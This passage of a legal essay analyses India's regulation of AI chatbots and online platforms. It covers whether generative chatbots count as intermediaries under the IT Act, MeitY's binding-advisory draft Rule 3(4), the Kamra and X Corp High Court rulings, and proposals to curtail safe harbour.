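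The critics can rely on the rights of Gemini's users, so they do not need to show that Gemini itself has rights. In a report edited by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), the political scientist Sangeeta Mahapatra includes the right to receive information among India's free-speech protections, citing a 1995 Supreme Court decision about the broadcasting of cricket. A voter who asks a chatbot about the prime minister is seeking information that such a right should cover. Relying on users' rights also avoids the question of whether a foreign company such as Google can invoke Article 19. The argument's weakness is that the broadcasters in the 1995 case were people and organisations with something to transmit, and it remains open whether the right extends to text that no person wrote.

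### Is a chatbot an intermediary?

According to Sinha's summary of another post on 4 March, Chandrasekhar reminded platforms that they could lose safe harbour if untested AI enabled unlawful content, and suggested that they could guard against this by seeking permission first. This seems to bypass the Court's holding on Section 79, under which a platform has to remove particular material only after a court order or a government notice. Under the minister's scheme, a platform could be at risk of losing safe harbour before anyone had identified any unlawful material.

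The Court narrowed only the condition about actual knowledge, so a platform that neglects due diligence can still lose safe harbour without a court order. Tripathy therefore warns that a company may get into difficulty by ignoring even a non-binding advisory if doing so breaches the IT Rules. Her warning holds for duties that the ministry took from Rule 3, such as telling users the consequences of sharing unlawful content. It does not support the requirement to seek permission, which Rule 3 does not mention.

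A more basic difficulty is that Gemini may not be an intermediary. Under the IT Act, an intermediary handles an electronic record for somebody else or "provides any service with respect to that record". Facebook does this with a user's post, but Gemini composes its own answer. Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) calls it questionable whether the definition covers models that generate content from prompts, and reports that a government committee has recommended clarifying the point.

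Rajkotwala and Ghopesh give the most careful answer. They argue that a company is an intermediary only for particular functions. The words "that record" imply a record that exists independently of the service. When Grok replies to a post on X, the post already exists, so the reply may count as a service with respect to it. The same applies when Amazon's assistant Rufus answers a question about a seller's listing. A prompt typed into an ordinary chatbot mostly triggers the answer, and if that were enough, almost any system that processes what users type could qualify as an intermediary.

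Indian courts have interpreted "any service" broadly. In *Amazon v. Amway*, the Delhi High Court accepted that an intermediary may store and deliver goods, though other people had listed those goods. But *Unpacking MeitY's Proposed IT Rules Amendments* describes a case in which a court denied Google safe harbour for advertisements because Google's systems predicted clicks and scored quality to decide which ones appeared. If choosing among existing advertisements is too active a role, writing a new answer should be too. The same piece also gives a counterargument, that a developer may lack a publisher's duties and deserve the protection a conduit gets. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh consider whether the law might treat the user as the output's originator, because the user's instructions prompt it. The output would then be third-party content.

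The law may therefore treat the same sentence about Modi differently depending on where it appears:

- If Gemini writes it in a private chat, Google is probably not an intermediary and may have to answer for it as a publisher.
- If Grok writes it under somebody's post, X has a better claim to safe harbour, though Rajkotwala and Ghopesh think the claim weakens if Grok has made something up.
- If a user copies it into a Facebook post, Facebook is an ordinary intermediary, and the 2015 holding protects it until a court order or a government notice arrives.

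DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* makes a similar distinction for platforms that host another company's AI tool. It treats the AI company as responsible for the output, while the platform keeps its safe harbour on the terms set in *Shreya Singhal*.

The government has not settled the question. On 29 July 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether chatbots are intermediaries and whether the government would issue guidelines to separate systems that generate content from those that only help people find it. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, by then a minister of state at MeitY, replied in writing that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh had proposed a similar approach two months earlier, but Prasada did not say how it applied to any actual chatbot.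 Outlook Business' *What is safe harbour and why is India rethinking it* reports that the government is also reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all under a proposed AI law.

If a chatbot's status as an intermediary depends on its function, the ministry could not assume in March 2024 that every chatbot was one. The Court's holding on Section 79 does not help a company whose chatbot is not an intermediary, because that chatbot has no safe harbour to lose. The ministry's position would also be weaker, because only intermediaries must meet Section 79's due diligence condition. If Gemini was not an intermediary, the ministry could not have used that condition to make Google seek permission for it. Tripathy says that applying the advisories to platforms that are not intermediaries would be an overreach that companies could challenge. This returns the dispute to Gupta's question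 about which law the ministry was using.

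## Can the ministry make its advisories binding?

The government can bind platforms by making rules under Section 87 of the IT Act, and Section 79 makes safe harbour depend on the due diligence duties in those rules. The government must publish the rules in the Official Gazette and lay them before both houses of Parliament. MeitY took none of these steps for its 2024 AI advisories, so a platform that ignored one broke the law only if it also broke a duty already in the Act or the IT Rules, such as telling users what content is prohibited. IAPP also says that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) adds that platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it, because no rule expressly tied compliance to safe harbour.

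### The draft rule of March 2026

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed such a rule. The draft, published with MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026), would add a Rule 3(4) to the 2021 IT Rules. (The complaints rule that the Court narrowed in 2015 was also numbered 3(4), but in the 2011 Rules.) An intermediary would have to obey almost any instrument the ministry issued, including formal orders, advisories, guidelines and clarifications, if it concerned the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of Part II of the Rules, which contains the due diligence duties. Compliance would count as due diligence under Section 79, so a platform could lose safe harbour for ignoring an advisory.

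The draft limits this power. Every such instrument must:

- be in writing;
- name the statutory provision or legal basis for it;
- specify which intermediaries it covers and what they have to do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

MeitY called the amendments "clarificatory and procedural" and said they would improve legal certainty and make its directions easier to enforce. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, told reporters on 7 April that the ministry would not exceed its authority and that the changes had nothing to do with current takedown orders, according to CIO Insider's *IT Rules Tweaks don't Expand Powers, May Ease Norms* (2026). He also said the ministry was considering merging its scattered advisories into one framework. Companies had asked whether advisories created enforceable duties, so the claim about legal certainty is fair. But a rule that makes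 a voluntary advisory compulsory changes the law, so it is hard to see the amendments as only clarificatory.

The ministry extended the consultation to 7 May. In August an official said the ministry might bring Rule 3(4) into law separately from the other amendments by publishing it in the Gazette, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). No later report shows that it has done so, so the rule was apparently still a draft in early December.

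Meanwhile the ministry has kept issuing advisories. In the latest, it asks platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, along with the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A. It would help people whose posts disappear, and Rule 3(4) would make it binding too. The objection to the rule therefore concerns who may create legal duties and how, and it would hold even if every advisory were sensible.

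### The objections

Unlike critics of the first AI advisory, critics of this draft connected it to *Shreya Singhal*. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) argues that the ruling requires platforms to act only on a court order or a government notice, and that Rule 3(4) would give mere administrative preferences the same force. SFLC.in (2026) objects in its comments to the ministry that the draft's list of binding instruments mentions neither court orders nor government notifications.

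This argument confuses two conditions of safe harbour. The Court's 2015 holding concerns the removal of particular material under Section 79(3)(b), whereas Rule 3(4) would work through the due diligence condition. An advisory to label AI-generated pictures would not require platforms to remove anything, and the Court did not hold that only a judge may order a label.

But the ruling limits what the ministry can do through due diligence. The old Rule 3(4) was also a due diligence rule, and the Court narrowed it to match its reading of the Act. If the ministry used the new Rule 3(4) to make platforms take down posts whenever a private person complained, it would restore the mechanism the Court removed. Such an advisory would also fail the draft's requirement that advisories be consistent with the Act.

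Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) make a narrower version of the argument in *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, written at a research centre of the National Law University Delhi. They say that *Shreya Singhal* requires a "notification", that Article 13 of the Constitution counts notifications as law, and that an advisory does not qualify. This reads too much into the word "notification". Section 79(3)(b) refers to a platform "being notified", which ordinarily means being told, and officials send these notices without publishing them in the Gazette.

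Sarkar and colleagues have a stronger argument under Section 87. A rule is *ultra vires*, or beyond the powers of whoever made it, if it goes further than the parent Act permits. They argue that Parliament let the government specify what due diligence involves, whereas Rule 3(4) would count every future instruction as due diligence before anyone knew its contents. They also object that Rule 3(4) would go before Parliament once, but the advisories issued under it never would.

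The government's best reply is that Parliament evidently expected guidelines, because Section 79(2)(c) requires intermediaries to observe due diligence and "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". However, Section 87 lists those guidelines among the subjects for which the government may make rules, which suggests that it has to prescribe them by rule each time. A rule that requires intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories skips that step. The ministry could still use an advisory to explain how an existing duty works in practice, but it would struggle to justify using one to add a new duty.

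Secrecy is another problem, because the draft does not require the ministry to publish its instructions or consult anyone. SFLC.in points to recent Department of Telecommunications directions on pre-installing the government's Sanchar Saathi app and tying messaging accounts to SIM cards. The department sent these directly to companies, and the public learned of them from journalists and content creators. Users cannot challenge an advisory they do not know exists, a point Hariharan had also made about confidential blocking orders.

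The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, had milder complaints. It asked for a clear line between binding directions and non-binding advisories, and warned that without one companies might do too little or remove too much. It also wanted a review procedure and time to phase in new duties. These changes would preserve some of the certainty MeitY wants without making everything compulsory.

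### Two High Courts, two outcomes

The Supreme Court has not ruled on anything quite like Rule 3(4). Two High Court decisions about other parts of the IT Rules give some idea of how a challenge might go, but they support different outcomes.

*Kunal Kamra v. Union of India* concerned a 2023 amendment covering information about the "business of the Central Government". If a government fact-checking unit labelled such information "fake or false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts to keep it off their services or risk losing their safe harbour. Kamra, a comedian who satirises politicians, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court. The two judges who heard the case disagreed in January 2024, and a third, A.S. Chandurkar, sided with Kamra that September.

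Chandurkar found the phrase "fake or false or misleading" vague because the rule did not define it. He also held that the rule restricted speech on grounds outside Article 19(2), exceeded the IT Act and had a chilling effect on platforms. He refused to save it by reading it down or by relying on the government lawyer's concessions. His reasoning follows *Shreya Singhal* closely, although the rule created no crime. His ruling therefore weakens the government's reply that its AI advisory could not be too vague because it carried no criminal penalty.

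In one respect, Chandurkar went further than the Supreme Court judges of 2015, who had accepted that Parliament may treat the internet differently. He saw no reason to check statements about the government online but not in print. The two positions are compatible if different treatment has to serve some purpose, since whether a claim about a ministry is false does not depend on where it appears.

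Sarkar and colleagues rely on *Kamra* for their argument about Section 87, and add that the Bombay court criticised the government for not laying the 2023 amendment before Parliament. They also cite *Agij Promotion* (2021) as a ruling that part of the IT Rules was ultra vires, but the same court only suspended a code of ethics for online publishers there while the litigation continued.

The Karnataka High Court reached the opposite result in *X Corp v. Union of India*. X challenged Sahyog, a Home Ministry portal through which central and state officials send platforms takedown notices based on Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 Rules. X argued that Section 79 only sets out when a platform loses an exemption and does not empower anyone to order a removal, so the government had to use Section 69A, with its committee and recorded reasons. In September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna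 dismissed the petition and upheld both the portal and the rule.

He distinguished *Shreya Singhal* mainly because it dealt with the 2011 Rules. He thought the 2021 Rules, which replaced them and were designed differently, needed their own interpretation. This is unconvincing for the Act, because the Supreme Court also interpreted Section 79(3)(b) of the Act, and Parliament has not changed that section's wording since. SFLC.in's *Event Note* (2026) records an argument from a meeting of lawyers, journalists and platforms that the 2021 Rules had already moved away from the standard in *Shreya Singhal*. If so, that is a reason to question the rules, since a ministry cannot amend an Act by rewriting the rules under it.

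The judge could have reached much of his result without this reasoning, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still allowed government notices. The Supreme Court had left open the harder question of whether officials could send them on a large scale without the safeguards of Section 69A.

Nagaprasanna also held that X could not rely on Article 19, because Article 19(1) gives its freedoms to "all citizens" and X Corp is an American company. The text supports him, but Indian citizens wrote most of the posts that Indian officials want removed, and they usually are not in court. The holding therefore leaves largely open whether the notices violate anyone's freedom of speech. It only prevents X, the party with the most money and the best records of the notices, from arguing that they do.

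SFLC.in criticised the judgment for its possible effects on free speech and procedural safeguards. Its longer analysis reports the intervenors' argument that an official decides at his own discretion whether a post is unlawful, and that a platform that disagrees risks prosecution. The intervenors also argued that the Supreme Court had approved blocking only under the 2009 procedure, and that Section 79 should be read together with Section 69A. The first argument describes the pressure on platforms well. The second goes somewhat beyond the 2015 judgment, because the Court did not make government notices under Section 79 subject to the 2009 procedure.

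The government has since added some safeguards. Under an amended Rule 3(1)(d), in force since 15 November 2025, a senior officer must issue each notice, state its legal basis and identify the material. Another official reviews the notices every month, but the author of a post still gets no hearing.

Neither case is over. The government's appeal in *Kamra* was pending in the Supreme Court when SFLC.in commented on draft Rule 3(4) in 2026. X has appealed against the Karnataka judgment, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*. Scroll reports that Kamra has also filed a separate petition against Sahyog and Rule 3(1)(d). As an Indian citizen he can invoke Article 19, so a court hearing his case cannot avoid the free-speech question the way the Karnataka court did with X.

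Rule 3(4) looks more like the rule in *Kamra* than the one in *X Corp*. In *X Corp* the government could point to words in the Act about notifying platforms of unlawful material, but for general instructions it has only the power to prescribe guidelines by rule. Still, a court might decline to strike down Rule 3(4) in advance, because its text allows only advisories consistent with the Act, and wait until the ministry issues one that isn't. *Shreya Singhal* would then matter more in a challenge to that advisory than in a challenge to the rule.

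### Duties made by formal rule

The ministry can regulate AI content without Rule 3(4), and it did so in rules notified on 10 February 2026. These followed an October 2025 draft and took effect ten days after notification. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images and video made or altered by computer so that they seem real. Platforms must label such material prominently and, where feasible, attach permanent metadata that helps trace it. They must also use technical measures against unlawful AI content, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. Routine editing in good faith is exempt. The final text dropped a proposal that labels cover a tenth of the picture (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*).

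The same rules cut the time for obeying a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. This limit applies beyond AI, and Human Rights Watch describes it as covering unlawful content generally. For complaints about intimate images or impersonation, the limit is two hours.

Newspaper reports by Singh and The New Indian Express (*Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content*, 2026) wrongly said in August that the ministry was proposing the three-hour limit, which had been law since February. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the Gazette on 26 February, corrects errors in the notification of 10 February, and the ministry's notice of 30 March lists that notification among the amendments already made.

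A formal rule can still be flawed. Three hours is very little time to decide whether a video is a forgery or a satire, and SFLC.in expects platforms to automate the decision and remove lawful posts. But unlike with the permission requirement in March 2024, people could read the draft and object to it, the ministry changed at least one part, and a court can examine a definite text.

### The talks about ending safe harbour

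A larger change may make Rule 3(4) less important. In November 2026 officials said the government was considering withdrawing safe harbour from platforms whose algorithms rank, promote or suppress users' posts. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quotes one official as saying that such a platform is "no longer just a pipeline". Messaging services that do not interfere with what people send each other would keep the protection. The talks are at an early stage, and the change would need an amendment to the IT Act.

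Free Press Journal, citing The Indian Express, lists several causes. Some in the establishment worried that algorithms had amplified the Opposition more than official messages, and Facebook had briefly withheld a video posted by Modi in July. In October, in a case brought by Just Rights for Children Alliance, the Supreme Court had also said that losing safe harbour is too drastic for routine breaches and too weak a deterrent against persistent ones. It recommended proportionate penalties such as fines, with loss of safe harbour as a last resort.

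This would weaken the ministry's advisories, because Rule 3(4) relies on the threat of removing safe harbour, and that threat would not affect a platform that no longer has it. But the platform would always be exposed to lawsuits and prosecutions over its users' posts, which would probably make it remove far more posts.

Officials are also discussing whether platforms should give advance notice of major product changes. This is milder than requiring permission, but platforms would again have to go to the government before releasing a finished product to users. If Parliament enacted the requirement, critics could not object that it lacked a statutory basis and would have to argue from Article 19(2) alone.

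### If the first advisory came back

SFLC.in's *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* (2026) warns that an advisory like the one on AI models would be binding if the ministry issued it after Rule 3(4) took effect. This is true of some of the advisory's contents. Suppose the ministry reissued the 1 March 2024 advisory under the new rule, and Meta then added an unapproved AI assistant to Facebook.

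The ministry would first have to name a legal basis for the permission requirement. In 2024 it cited only Rule 3(1)(b), on prohibited content. It could now also cite the February rules and argue that testing a model in advance implements the duty to use technical measures against unlawful AI content. That might support a requirement to test, but waiting for an official's approval is a separate duty that appears nowhere in the Act or the Rules. Meta could therefore argue that the advisory failed the draft's consistency test. The February rules also cover only audio and visual material, so they are a poor basis for controlling a chatbot's written answers.

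The ministry would also have to state an advisory's scope in the document itself, so an exemption for start-ups could no longer depend on a minister's posts on X. The draft does not expressly require definitions, but an advisory that left "unreliable" undefined would not clearly specify what companies had to do.

If the advisory survived these objections, Meta would face much more serious consequences than in 2024. ThePrint reads the draft as meaning that a platform that disobeys could be liable for all the content on its systems, while Sarkar and colleagues refer to a loss of immunity for the content concerned. On ThePrint's reading, Meta could be liable for a defamatory post by a user who had never used the assistant. The Supreme Court's remarks in October about drastic consequences would help Meta argue against that.

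Google might not face this risk with Gemini as a separate chatbot, because Rule 3(4) would apply only to intermediaries and Gemini may not be one. The reissued advisory would then most affect social networks that add AI features, and might not cover Gemini, whose answer about Modi started the dispute.

A binding advisory would help Meta in one respect, because ministers could no longer say that compliance was voluntary and a court would have something definite to strike down. In Karnataka, Meta's American parent could not invoke Article 19 while the *X Corp* judgment stands, but it could still argue that the advisory exceeded the ministry's powers under the IT Act. An Indian user who wanted the assistant could bring the free-speech claim, provided the ministry had published the advisory or someone had leaked it.
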